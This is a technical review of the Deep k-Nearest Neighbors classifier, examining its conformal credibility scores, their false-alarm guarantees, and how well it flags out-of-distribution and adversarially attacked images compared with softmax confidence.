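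*Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016) uses p-values that count each tied score as a fraction τ, a random number between 0 and 1. An input with a score of 0 in the worked example would have a p-value of 0.55 + 0.45τ, so the p-values that were all 1 would be spread evenly between 0.55 and 1. In the idealised case, where the distribution of scores is known exactly, the rate of false rejections then equals the threshold. However, the same image can get a different credibility each time it is computed.

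### One calibration set, many inputs

The limit of 10.12% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new inputs. In practice, people draw one calibration set and use it for every input. If that set contains unusually few difficult examples, ordinary inputs will get lower credibility scores than they should, and the rejection rate will stay too high until someone replaces the set.

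Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows how far the rate can drift. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set is good enough to keep the rate at or below

t + √(−ln δ / 2n)

For t = 0.1, n = 750 and δ = 0.05, this is 14.5%. Vovk also gives a sharper version based on the binomial distribution. The last column below shows the limits it gives for DkNN's formula with 750 calibration examples.

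| Credibility threshold | Limit on clean rejections, on average | Limit that at least 95% of calibration sets meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 0.40% |
| 0.01 | 1.07% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 5.06% | 6.4% |
| 0.10 | 10.12% | 12.0% |

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the same problem for detectors that test only whether an input comes from the usual source. They construct adjusted p-values that are valid at all thresholds at once for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets. This stronger guarantee sometimes makes outliers harder to detect.

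Sharing a calibration set also makes the p-values of different inputs correlated, because an unlucky set shifts them all in the same direction. This matters when many p-values are combined to test whether a batch contains anything strange. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's test, a common way to combine p-values, then raises too many false alarms. When the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size, a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. By their formula, the rate would be about 33% with 750 calibration examples and a batch as large as Sitawarin and Wagner's test set.

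Even when a threshold limits the share of clean inputs rejected, most rejections can be mistaken. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are foreign and a threshold of 0.1 rejects all of them. If it also rejects 10% of the 9,900 clean inputs, 990 of the 1,090 rejections (91%) are mistaken. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which adjusts the threshold to the whole list of p-values, can keep the share of mistaken rejections below a chosen level on average.

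Their result concerns p-values that compare inputs without using labels. DkNN could supply such p-values if it scored each calibration example with its winning label instead of its true one. This would treat calibration examples and new inputs alike and remove the effect of classification errors described for SVHN.

### Unequal classes and changing conditions

A 10% limit on rejections across all ordinary inputs can still allow rejection rates to differ widely between groups. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.1 would reject the two calibration examples with the highest scores. Both are in class B, so the rejection rate is 10% across all 20 examples, but two in seven for class B and zero for A and C.

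This also shows that exchangeability can fail without any foreign or adversarial inputs. If all new inputs belonged to class B, the threshold would reject about 29% of them, even though each would be a normal example of its class. A new camera or different lighting could have a similar effect.

Comparing each label only with calibration examples of its own class solves part of this problem. Vovk proves that the limit then holds within each class. It therefore also holds when the mix of classes changes, as long as the examples within each class stay the same. However, the limit becomes less reliable. With 75 calibration examples per digit, the average limit at t = 0.1 is 8/76, or 10.5%, but the limit that 95% of calibration sets meet rises from 12% to about 17%.

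The guarantee cannot usefully be extended to every individual input. That would require prediction sets, which contain all labels with a p-value above t, to include the true label with probability at least 1 − t for each possible input separately. Vovk shows that, unless particular inputs recur exactly, any method meeting this requirement must include almost every label almost every time. For ten digits and t = 0.1, the sets would contain at least nine labels on average.

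Foreign and attacked inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration examples, so the proof does not limit how high or low their credibility can be. Even a random nonconformity score would give valid p-values for ordinary inputs, but foreign inputs would then have the same distribution of credibilities. How well DkNN detects foreign and attacked inputs depends on whether their neighbours disagree more than those of ordinary inputs, which only experiments can show.

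### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Researchers use "calibrated" in two senses. In conformal prediction, it means that error rates don't exceed a chosen level. *Conformal prediction (old series of working papers)*, a list of papers by Vovk and his colleagues, uses this sense when it describes inductive methods as "automatically calibrated". In most work on neural networks, it means that the score matches accuracy, so that 70% of the predictions with a score of 0.7 are correct.

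Papernot and McDaniel build their score with the first kind of calibration but test it for the second, using reliability diagrams, which group test predictions by score and show each group's accuracy. Ideally, predictions with a credibility between 0.6 and 0.7 would be right about 65% of the time. They acknowledge that softmax confidence appears closer to this ideal than credibility does on clean images. They reply that softmax confidence is above 0.8 for almost all test images, while credibility uses more of its range on difficult data such as SVHN, but a wide range of scores does not show that the scores match accuracy.

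On MNIST, credibility does not match accuracy. If it did at every level of credibility, the mean credibility over all images would equal the overall accuracy, but Sitawarin and Wagner report a mean credibility of 0.66 and an accuracy of 98.83%. The mismatch is greatest at low credibility. Their threshold of 0.1 rejected at most 8.85% of the test set, including correctly classified images that made up 7.68% of the test set. DkNN had therefore classified at least 87% of the rejected images correctly, whereas at most 10% would be correct if credibility matched accuracy.

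A credibility score is a p-value, so it can be low even when the classifier is right. A valid p-value without ties is below 0.1 for about a tenth of ordinary inputs, even if the classifier never makes a mistake. For example, a handwritten digit can get a low score because it looks unusual and still be easy to classify.

Papernot and McDaniel also call credibility scores "well calibrated" when they are low on inputs that the training data does not support. This is a claim about detecting such inputs, and neither kind of calibration implies it.

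### What confidence does and does not mean

Papernot and McDaniel describe confidence as a probability too. They say it indicates how likely the prediction is to be correct, and they explain it using the probability that some other label is the true one. This cannot be right, because the foreign image in the worked example has a confidence of 1 even though none of the labels is correct.

Confidence does have a weaker guarantee, which follows from the same limit. If DkNN predicts the wrong label for an ordinary input, the true label's p-value is at most the second-largest. If the confidence is also at least 0.95, the second-largest p-value is at most 0.05. With 750 calibration examples, DkNN can therefore make a wrong prediction with confidence of at least 0.95 on at most 38/751 of ordinary inputs, or 5.06%.

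The 5.06% is a share of all ordinary inputs, not of the predictions with high confidence. If only half of the inputs had a confidence of at least 0.95, up to about 10% of those predictions could be wrong. The guarantee also adds little for an accurate classifier. DkNN misclassifies about 1% of MNIST images, so confident errors can make up at most about 1% of inputs, which is already below 5%.

### Methods that aim for probabilities

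Someone who wants a score that matches accuracy can use a related method, the inductive Venn-ABERS predictor. Peck, Goossens and Saeys (2020), in *Detecting adversarial manipulation using inductive Venn-ABERS predictors*, apply it to classifiers with two classes, 0 and 1. The method also needs a calibration set, but uses the labels to learn how often examples at each level of the classifier's score belong to class 1.

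The method adds the new input to the calibration set twice, first with label 0 and then with label 1. Each time, it uses isotonic regression to fit the non-decreasing curve closest to the labels. The heights of the two curves at the new input's score are p₀ and p₁. Peck and colleagues interpret them as lower and upper bounds on the probability of class 1.

Suppose that five calibration examples, in order of increasing score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, and that the new input's score falls between the last two. If the new input has label 0, the sequence becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The fitted curve cannot decrease, so the best fit gives the third, fourth and fifth examples their average, and p₀ is 1/3. If the new input has label 1, the sequence becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Only the third and fourth examples need averaging, so the new input keeps its value of 1, and p₁ is 1. The interval from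 0.33 to 1 is wide because there are only five calibration examples.

Peck and colleagues reject an input when this interval is too wide, meaning that the probability of the label is uncertain. DkNN instead rejects an input when it fits every label worse than most calibration examples fit theirs. The Venn-ABERS guarantee also depends on exchangeability, so Peck and colleagues had to test their detector on attacked inputs experimentally. Their version handles only two classes, though they note that it could be extended to more.

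### Is DkNN "statistically well-founded"?

Papernot also co-authored *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022), which calls DkNN's uncertainty estimation "not statistically well-founded". The paper proposes a successor that tests distances to neighbours instead of counting their labels, and states that this method computes proper p-values.

This criticism is too harsh on DkNN's p-values for ordinary inputs. Their formula is standard apart from the missing "+1", and the limit on false alarms holds for any network and any finite calibration set. Sitawarin and Wagner's rejection rate is also consistent with that limit. The criticism is fairer when applied to how Papernot and McDaniel interpreted the scores, because they treated confidence as a probability and judged credibility by how well it matched accuracy.

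Dziedzic and colleagues also want to control a different error, which is accepting an input that should be rejected. They argue that this is often more dangerous than rejecting a good input, as when a classifier labels a malignant tumour benign. For each label, DkNN tests the hypothesis that the input is ordinary and the label is correct, and rejects it only when there is enough evidence against it. This limits how often DkNN rejects good inputs. The default in p-DkNN is to abstain, and it accepts an input only when there is enough evidence to do so.

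DkNN's guarantee does not limit how often it mistakes strange inputs for ordinary ones. No detector could limit this for every kind of strange input, because some may produce the same scores as ordinary inputs.

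## How well does credibility flag inputs from another distribution?

In a test on small image networks, credibility detected inputs from another distribution better than softmax confidence on two datasets and worse on two. The test used thresholds at which both scores accepted nearly the same share of clean images. Papernot and McDaniel's earlier experiment seemed to show a clear advantage for credibility, but it compared average scores.

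### The 2018 experiment

Papernot and McDaniel ran this experiment on two of their three networks, those for MNIST digits and SVHN house numbers. They gave each network images from another dataset with the same format but no classes in common. The MNIST network received notMNIST letters, and the SVHN network received CIFAR-10 photographs. They also rotated each network's own test images by 45 degrees. A rotated digit still belongs to its class, but networks tend to classify such images badly unless their training included rotated examples.

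| Network | Inputs | Mean softmax confidence | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | notMNIST letters | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

Credibility is lower in every row, and Papernot and McDaniel concluded that it reflects the lack of support from the training data. In their introduction, they report credibility "below 10%" on such inputs and softmax confidence of 20% to 50%. The credibility figure holds only for the MNIST network, since both SVHN averages are well above 10%.

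Papernot and Frosst later presented the same four comparisons with the scores grouped into bins of width 0.1. They reported low credibility on all the notMNIST images, whereas softmax confidence was medium to high on a large share of them.

### Why a lower average is not better detection

Credibility is also lower than softmax confidence on clean images. When Dziedzic and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022, clean MNIST digits had a mean credibility of 66% and a mean softmax confidence of 99%. For clean SVHN images, the averages were 45% and 92%. A low score helps flag images from another distribution only if clean images rarely score as low.

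A score's average on inputs from another distribution can be lowered without improving detection. Suppose a network gives clean images a softmax confidence of 0.99 and images from another distribution 0.80. Raising both numbers to the tenth power gives 0.90 and 0.11. The second average is now much lower, but the images keep the same order, so the new score separates them no better than the old one.

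The 2018 averages support softmax confidence more than credibility on MNIST. With ten classes, softmax confidence cannot fall below 10%, so if it averages 33% on the letters, at most a third of them can have a confidence above 0.8. Papernot and McDaniel say that almost all clean test images exceed this level. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore have rejected at least two thirds of the letters but few clean test images. An average credibility of 6% guarantees less, because up to 60% of the letters could still have a credibility above 0.1. A threshold of 0.1 could also reject about 10% of clean digits.

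These are limits on what the averages allow, not measured pass rates.

### A re-test with matched thresholds

Dziedzic and colleagues measured pass rates, mainly to evaluate their own successor to DkNN. They used the network designs from the 2018 paper and kept k = 75 for DkNN. They added Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) to MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB (traffic signs). For each dataset, they chose one threshold for softmax confidence and another for credibility so that nearly the same share of clean inputs passed each one.

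| Network | Accuracy without rejection | Softmax threshold | Credibility threshold | Clean pass rate, softmax | Clean pass rate, credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 0.974 | 0.05 | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.5% | 0.952 | 0.11 | 90.8% | 90.9% |
| SVHN | 90.2% | 0.672 | 0.08 | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| GTSRB | 92.8% | 0.870 | 0.04 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The accuracy column is for the plain network. The credibility thresholds are low because each one is also roughly the maximum fraction of clean inputs that would be rejected. An image from another distribution with a credibility of 0.08 would look poorly supported, but it would still pass the MNIST threshold.

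An image whose two scores equalled the 2018 averages in any of the first table's four rows would pass the credibility threshold for that dataset but fail the softmax confidence threshold. The comparison is rough, because few images are exactly average and Dziedzic and colleagues trained their own networks. Still, it shows that many images can be accepted even when the average credibility is 6%.

Each network then received images from two other datasets and its own test images rotated by 45 degrees. The next table gives the pass rates, with the lower one in each row in bold.

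| Network | Inputs | Softmax confidence | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | notMNIST | **20.0%** | 23.5% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | **6.8%** | 30.0% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | **39.9%** | 43.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 77.4% | **41.4%** |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 74.8% | **44.1%** |
| Fashion-MNIST | Rotated clothing | 67.5% | **25.1%** |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52.1% | **32.2%** |
| SVHN | GTSRB | 54.5% | **33.0%** |
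| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 53.5% | **16.5%** |
| GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | **16.9%** | 28.1% |
| GTSRB | SVHN | **21.4%** | 30.9% |
| GTSRB | Rotated signs | **55.6%** | 57.2% |

Each score has the lower pass rate in six of the twelve rows. The gaps are larger in the rows where credibility is lower, so its pass rate averages 34% over all the rows, against 45% for softmax confidence. But these averages depend heavily on which datasets the test includes. With only MNIST and GTSRB, softmax confidence would have had the lower pass rate in every row.

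Neither score is a dependable filter. Credibility let through at least 23% of the images from every foreign dataset, and up to 44%, while rejecting between 4% and 11% of clean images. The results give only one figure per row, with no indication of how much it would vary if the networks were retrained. The 1.6-point difference between the scores on rotated traffic signs could easily be due to chance in training, but the 36-point difference on Fashion-MNIST with notMNIST letters is much less likely to be.

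On SVHN, credibility rejected 0.8 percentage points more of the clean images. This slightly favours credibility in the comparison, but it is too small to explain differences of 20 points or more.

### The averages in the two experiments

Dziedzic and colleagues also give mean scores, so their results can be set beside those from 2018.

| Network and inputs | Softmax, 2018 | Softmax, 2022 | Credibility, 2018 | Credibility, 2022 |
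|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, notMNIST | 33% | 94.2% | 6% | 6.3% |
| MNIST, rotated | 31% | 83.7% | 9% | 16.6% |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 52% | 68.8% | 15% | 8.8% |
| SVHN, rotated | 33% | 69.3% | 18% | 6.1% |

Average credibility stays between 6% and 18% in both the 2018 and 2022 experiments. Softmax confidence is far higher in the 2022 experiment, even though the network designs are the same. On notMNIST, the 2022 figure is close to the 92% that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured on a different small network, so the 33% from 2018 is the outlier. Neither paper explains the difference.

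The notMNIST row shows most clearly how averages can mislead. In 2022, the letters had an average softmax confidence of 94% and an average credibility of 6%, yet more of them passed the credibility threshold than the softmax threshold. The softmax threshold for digits was 0.974, high enough to reject 80% of the letters despite their high average confidence. If the 94% average and the 80% rejection rate are both right, the rejected letters must have had an average confidence of at least 0.93, so many of them fell just short of the threshold.

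The 2022 averages may be unreliable, because at least two other averages in the same table are wrong or very doubtful. For the Fashion-MNIST network, the averages on MNIST digits are identical to those on clean clothing images for all three methods that Dziedzic and colleagues tested. For the SVHN network, the mean credibility on traffic signs is given as 0.017, but if 33% of the signs passed a threshold of 0.08, the mean must be at least 0.026. The pass rates are not calculated from either average.

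### False alarms above the guaranteed limit

A credibility threshold of 0.05 rejected 4.4% of clean MNIST images, and a threshold of 0.11 rejected 9.1% of clean Fashion-MNIST images. Both rates are below their thresholds, which is consistent with the conformal guarantee.

On SVHN, however, a threshold of 0.08 rejected 10.8% of clean images, and on GTSRB, a threshold of 0.04 rejected 10.0%. If the calibration sets had 750 and 850 examples, as in the 2018 setup, the average rejection rates should be at most about 8.1% and 4.1%. An unlucky calibration set might explain much of the excess on SVHN, but it is unlikely to explain the GTSRB rate, which is more than twice the limit. The calibration examples may have been easier than the test images, or the implementation may have departed from the original formula.

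The comparison with softmax confidence is still fair, because Dziedzic and colleagues matched the clean pass rates they observed. But a user who set the GTSRB threshold at 0.04, expecting about 4% false alarms, would have had 10%.

### When accepting a rotated image is not a mistake

A detector should reject foreign images because no label the network can give them is right. A rotated image still has a correct label, so accepting it is a mistake only if the prediction is wrong. For each method, the pass rate multiplied by the accuracy on accepted images gives the share of all rotated images that were both accepted and classified correctly.

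| Rotated images from | Softmax: accepted, right | Softmax: accepted, wrong | DkNN: accepted, right | DkNN: accepted, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32.6% | 7.3% | 34.6% | 9.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.5% | 58.1% | 8.9% | 16.2% |
| SVHN | 18.8% | 34.7% | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| GTSRB | 10.0% | 45.6% | 11.3% | 45.9% |

DkNN accepted four percentage points more of the rotated MNIST digits, but half of the increase came from correct predictions, so its higher pass rate is only partly a drawback.

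DkNN's advantage is greatest on Fashion-MNIST, where it accepted nearly as many correct predictions as the plain network but fewer than a third as many wrong ones. On SVHN's rotated house numbers, it also accepted far fewer wrong predictions, but it lost correct ones in the same proportion, so about 36% of the accepted predictions were right with either method. On GTSRB, both methods accepted a wrong prediction for almost half of the rotated signs.

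### What might explain the split

Whether credibility or softmax confidence better flags unfamiliar inputs depends on the network rather than on the kind of input. For a given network, the score that does better on one unfamiliar dataset also does better on the other and on the rotated images. On notMNIST letters, for example, softmax confidence does better with the MNIST network, while credibility does better with the Fashion-MNIST network.

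Pass rates on foreign datasets vary much more for softmax confidence (7% to 77%) than for credibility (23% to 44%). Credibility tends to do better where softmax confidence fails badly, so explaining its advantage means explaining those failures as well as any contribution from DkNN.

The network's accuracy is one possible explanation. Credibility did better than the softmax threshold on the two least accurate networks and worse on the two most accurate. A less accurate network is unsure about more clean images, so the softmax threshold has to be low to accept 90% of them. This fits SVHN, where the threshold was only 0.672, but not Fashion-MNIST, where the threshold was 0.952 and three quarters of the foreign images still passed. With only four networks split evenly, the two where credibility did better would also be the two least accurate one time in six by chance.

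The softmax result on SVHN may depend more on the particular network than on the score. A different SVHN network tested by Hein and colleagues accepted 34.8% of CIFAR-10 images when it accepted 95% of clean SVHN images. In the re-test, credibility accepted 32.2% of CIFAR-10 images, but it also accepted only 89.2% of clean SVHN images. At that lower clean acceptance rate, Hein and colleagues' network would accept fewer CIFAR-10 images too, which might remove DkNN's advantage.

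Another possible cause is how the hidden layers arrange the classes. If a layer has already gathered each class into a separate cluster, an image from another distribution may fall near one cluster, so that its nearest neighbours all have the same label and DkNN cannot flag it.

In *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019) changed the training objective to keep the classes mixed in the hidden layers, which improved uncertainty estimates on outliers. The outliers stood out because fewer of their neighbours than normal came from the predicted class. But mixing also gives clean images neighbours with other labels, so it improves detection only if outliers lose more neighbours from the predicted class than clean images do.

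This might explain why credibility did poorly on MNIST, whose tidy digits should be easy to separate. It is a less convincing explanation for GTSRB, whose photographs span 43 classes. The low threshold of 0.04 on GTSRB suggests that some clean signs had very little support from their neighbours, and a threshold low enough to accept those signs also accepts images from another distribution. Training several networks on each dataset, with and without the changed objective, would help distinguish these explanations.

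### Tests on larger networks

The networks in the matched comparison have only a few layers. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) raises the question of whether DkNN would remain fast and accurate on large datasets. Two groups have tried DkNN on residual networks, which are much deeper, but they used the small images of CIFAR-10.

Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, tested their own implementation of DkNN on an MNIST network given notMNIST letters and on a CIFAR-10 residual network given SVHN house numbers. They also gave the CIFAR-10 network images from CIFAR-100 classes that do not occur in CIFAR-10. This test is harder because the new images are also photographs of objects and differ mainly in what they show. The researchers added some random noise to each set of foreign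 images.

They varied the share of foreign images and measured how well each detector ranked them. One of their measures covers only thresholds that reject at most 5% of clean images. Their own detector, which tests the neighbours' labels separately at each layer, did better than DkNN in every case. The best results came from a detector that was trained with examples of foreign images, although the test used different foreign classes.

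Dziedzic and colleagues ran a further comparison in the same framework and found DkNN more competitive. On an SVHN network, it performed about as well as their own method and clearly better than the other methods that need no foreign examples, including Raghuram and colleagues'. On a 34-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, it slightly outperformed Dziedzic and colleagues' method. The gap between DkNN and its successors is therefore inconsistent.

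Neither comparison on residual networks includes softmax confidence. They show how DkNN ranks among more elaborate detectors, but not whether it improves on the score the network already provides.

### Recent benchmarks and similar names

Recent benchmarks of out-of-distribution detection often include a nearest-neighbour method, but usually not the deep k-nearest-neighbour classifier (DkNN). *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the name "deep k-nearest neighbor" for a detector that measures the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in a single representation. The KNN results in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) and *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) also come from distance-based detectors. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) calls its own detector D-KNN. DkNN uses distance only to find the neighbours, so good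 results for these methods are not evidence that its credibility score works.

*DANCE* (Feng, Reich and colleagues, 2026) tests DkNN itself, but for building prediction sets rather than flagging inputs from another distribution. A prediction set contains every label whose p-value is above a chosen level. The tests use image representations from CLIP, a large network trained on images and text, with a small adapter fitted for each of 11 datasets. This version of DkNN searches one layer for 75 neighbours, using a distance that the adapter has learned instead of the cosine. It draws the neighbours from the calibration set, whereas the original draws them from the training data.

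At the larger of the two error rates tested, the prediction sets should contain the true label at least 90% of the time. The table gives averages over the 11 datasets for one of the two CLIP networks, a vision transformer. The softmax-style method ranks the adapter's class scores and adds labels to the set, starting with the highest-scoring one.

| Target | Method | True label in the set | Labels per set |
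|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | DkNN, one layer | 93.6% | 4.26 |
| 90% | Softmax-style sets (RAPS) | 90.4% | 2.21 |
| 90% | DANCE | 93.0% | 2.49 |
| 95% | DkNN, one layer | 96.7% | 7.50 |
| 95% | Softmax-style sets (RAPS) | 95.2% | 5.29 |
| 95% | DANCE | 96.3% | 4.96 |

DkNN met the coverage target on average but with larger prediction sets, almost twice the size of the softmax-style ones at the 90% target. Ties may explain part of the difference, since a count of 75 neighbours can take only 76 values and tied scores make the sets contain the true label more often than necessary. The 85.6% accuracy that Feng and colleagues list for DkNN is the adapter's, and six other methods in the comparison share it.

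DkNN had one advantage at the 95% target, where its coverage varied least from class to class. On average, the share of a class's images whose prediction set contained the true label differed from 95% by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the softmax-style sets.

Feng and colleagues tested only images from the same source as the calibration images. An image from another source would get an empty prediction set if its credibility were at or below the chosen level, which could serve as a warning.

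## How well does credibility flag adversarial examples?

Credibility flags adversarial examples better than softmax confidence does, but it still misses many. When Dziedzic and colleagues matched the thresholds of the two scores, DkNN accepted 65% to 95% of the images altered by PGD, an attack that does not target DkNN. Attacks designed for DkNN have reduced its accuracy on MNIST digits to zero.

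### The argument from layer to layer

Papernot and McDaniel's case for DkNN as a defence follows an image through the network:

1. An adversarial image starts in its true class. The alteration is slight, so the image still shows what it showed before.
2. The network's output places the image in a wrong class.
3. At least one layer must therefore have moved the image from its true class towards the wrong one.
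4. The nearest training examples should mostly have the true label before that layer and the wrong label after it.

DkNN counts votes from all the layers, so an adversarial image whose nearest neighbours change from the true class to another partway through the network should get a divided vote and low credibility. If the change comes late enough, the true label may even get the most votes.

The first three steps are hard to dispute as long as the alteration is slight. Step 4 is a claim about the data, and it may be false. The class in step 1 is what a person sees in the image, but in step 4 it depends on which training examples produce similar activations. An image that clearly shows a 7 can still have 1s as its nearest neighbours at an early layer. DkNN also never compares raw pixels. Its first search uses the output of the first layer, so if that layer has already moved the image close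 to examples of another class, the neighbours may agree on the wrong label at every layer.

*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) builds a detector on the same drift from the true class to a wrong one, but it does not re-test DkNN.

### How reliable are the early layers?

Papernot and McDaniel examined step 4 by counting the different labels among the 75 neighbours at each layer. The count falls from the first layer to the last for both clean and attacked images, but it is higher for attacked images at the lower layers. They conclude that the attack creates ambiguity in the early layers, which later leads to the network's mistake.

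This is weaker than the claim in step 4. If the early layers kept an attacked image firmly in its true class, its neighbours there would agree about as well as those of a clean image. They agree less, which is enough to lower the credibility but does not show that the true label is the most common among them. The number of candidate labels also does not show how the votes divide. It is two whether 75 neighbours split 74 to 1 or 38 to 37.

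Sitawarin and Wagner examined the neighbours of digits attacked in several ways. At the first layer, the neighbours generally still had the true label. In the later layers, most had the wrong label, and at the last layer almost all did.

DkNN can misclassify an adversarial image but still flag it with low credibility. For example, if all 75 neighbours at the first layer have the true label and all 225 at the other three layers have the same wrong label, DkNN predicts the wrong label with a nonconformity score of 75. The credibility is the share of calibration digits with at least 75 disagreeing neighbours, which should be small for a dataset as clean as MNIST.

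Li and colleagues found that DkNN's vote over all layers was more accurate on adversarial Fashion-MNIST images than a vote at the last convolutional layer alone. The full vote adds the output layer and two earlier convolutional layers. It raised accuracy from 23.2% to 31.7% on images altered by FGSM, and from 5.8% to 16.3% on images altered by BIM. The gain probably comes from the earlier layers, because after a successful attack most of the neighbours at the output layer belong to the wrong class.

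The early layers may help less with photographs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, note that nearest neighbours in pixel space classify CIFAR-10 poorly, whereas the same method gets about 96% of MNIST digits right. They also tested which layers DkNN should search when an attacker targets nearest-neighbour classifiers. For this they used a deeper CIFAR-10 network with five blocks of convolutional layers, trained on attacked images to make it more robust.

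| Blocks searched | DkNN accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 4 | 36.7% |
| 3 and 4 | 41.0% |
| 2 to 4 | 41.5% |
| 1 to 4 | 41.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 40.1% |

With five neighbours per layer, adding the third block raised accuracy by about four points, but the first two blocks added almost nothing. With ten neighbours, adding the first two blocks lowered accuracy slightly.

### Accuracy on attacked images

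Papernot and McDaniel attacked their three networks with FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner, then measured how many of the altered images each network and its DkNN classified correctly. None of the three attacks takes DkNN into account.

| Dataset | Attack | ε | Network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | no fixed limit | 0.7% | 94.4% |
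| SVHN | FGSM | 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM | 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | no fixed limit | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | no fixed limit | 3.0% | 74.5% |

DkNN is more accurate in every row, but how much accuracy it recovers depends mainly on the attack. It classifies most Carlini-Wagner images correctly but misclassifies more than 80% of BIM images on all three datasets.

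Li and colleagues list the same DkNN accuracies as the 2018 paper for FGSM and BIM on MNIST and SVHN. All four figures match to the first decimal place, so they were probably copied and should not count as a replication.

DkNN recovers much more accuracy when the attacker has prepared the images on a different network. Li and colleagues took MNIST images altered to fool one network and gave them to LeNet5, another small network. LeNet5 alone classified 68.4% of the FGSM images and 47.5% of the BIM images correctly. Adding DkNN raised these figures to 81.4% and 72.6%.

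### Why DkNN recovers Carlini-Wagner examples

Papernot and McDaniel found that Carlini-Wagner images have especially few neighbours with the label the network predicts. They suggest that this is why DkNN so often recovers the true label.

The attack's settings may explain the small number. Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest successful change, and Papernot and McDaniel used a margin of zero, so the wrong class only has to score slightly higher than the others. The search therefore favours an image that only just crosses the boundary between two classes. Its representations differ little from those of the clean image, so at most layers it should have nearly the same neighbours, which carry the true label.

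BIM can keep changing an image after it crosses the decision boundary. With 100 steps on MNIST and 20 on the other datasets, it can push the image deep into the wrong class. FGSM takes only one step, so it usually gets less far. This matches the order of the results on all three datasets, where DkNN recovers the most Carlini-Wagner images and the fewest BIM images.

The 94.4% result on MNIST therefore shows that DkNN can undo attacks that barely succeed. It provides little evidence about how DkNN handles Carlini-Wagner attacks with a larger margin, for which Papernot and McDaniel did not report results.

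### The credibility of the remaining errors

DkNN can still be useful when it misclassifies an image, as long as the prediction has low credibility. Papernot and McDaniel report that most attacked GTSRB images had a credibility below 0.5. When credibility was high, DkNN had often recovered the true label. The network's softmax confidence in its wrong answers was often above 0.9 under FGSM and BIM attacks.

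A credibility below 0.5 is a weak sign of an attack, because many clean images score that low too. In Dziedzic and colleagues' re-test, clean GTSRB images had an average credibility of 0.46, and the threshold that accepted 90% of them was 0.04. That threshold would also accept an attacked image with a credibility of 0.3.

Papernot and McDaniel also noticed that BIM misled DkNN more than the other two attacks did. They suggest that BIM gives the image some characteristics of the wrong class, which would also explain why BIM images often fool other networks. Neighbours would then support the wrong label at more layers, raising its credibility.

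### Pass rates at matched thresholds

In their re-test, Dziedzic and colleagues also used FGSM and PGD attacks, with the same thresholds as for out-of-distribution inputs. The last two columns below give the share of all attacked images that were accepted with a wrong label.

| Network | Attack | Softmax pass rate | Credibility pass rate | Softmax: accepted, wrong | DkNN: accepted, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
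| MNIST | FGSM | 68.0% | 37.3% | 66.5% | 31.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM | 93.3% | 67.2% | 84.4% | 40.5% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 82.8% | 48.5% | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 48.9% | 41.7% | 44.3% | 33.4% |
| MNIST | PGD | 99.9% | 64.6% | 98.9% | 63.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 100% | 69.3% | 93.9% | 57.9% |
| SVHN | PGD | 100% | 94.6% | 97.0% | 91.8% |
| GTSRB | PGD | 100% | 85.0% | 98.8% | 83.5% |

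Credibility has a lower pass rate than softmax confidence in all eight rows. The advantage is more consistent than on out-of-distribution inputs, where each score did better half of the time. But softmax confidence detects almost no PGD images, so it is easy to beat there. On every dataset, DkNN accepted more than half of the PGD images with a wrong label.

On SVHN, at a credibility threshold of 0.08, DkNN accepted 94.6% of the PGD images but only 89.2% of the clean ones, so an attacked image was more likely to pass than a clean one. This happened even though mean credibility was lower on PGD images (0.38) than on clean ones (0.45). Clean SVHN images have a wide range of scores, including some very low ones, while PGD must have left nearly all its images above the threshold.

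The strength of these attacks is unclear. The paper's main text gives ε = 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN and GTSRB, but according to its appendix, the attacks used the 2018 settings, which are different. This makes the results hard to compare with those from 2018 but does not affect the comparison between the two scores.

### When a bare majority is enough

The way DkNN calculates credibility helps explain why so many PGD images pass on SVHN and GTSRB. An input whose winning label has at least half the votes has a credibility no lower than DkNN's error rate on the calibration set.

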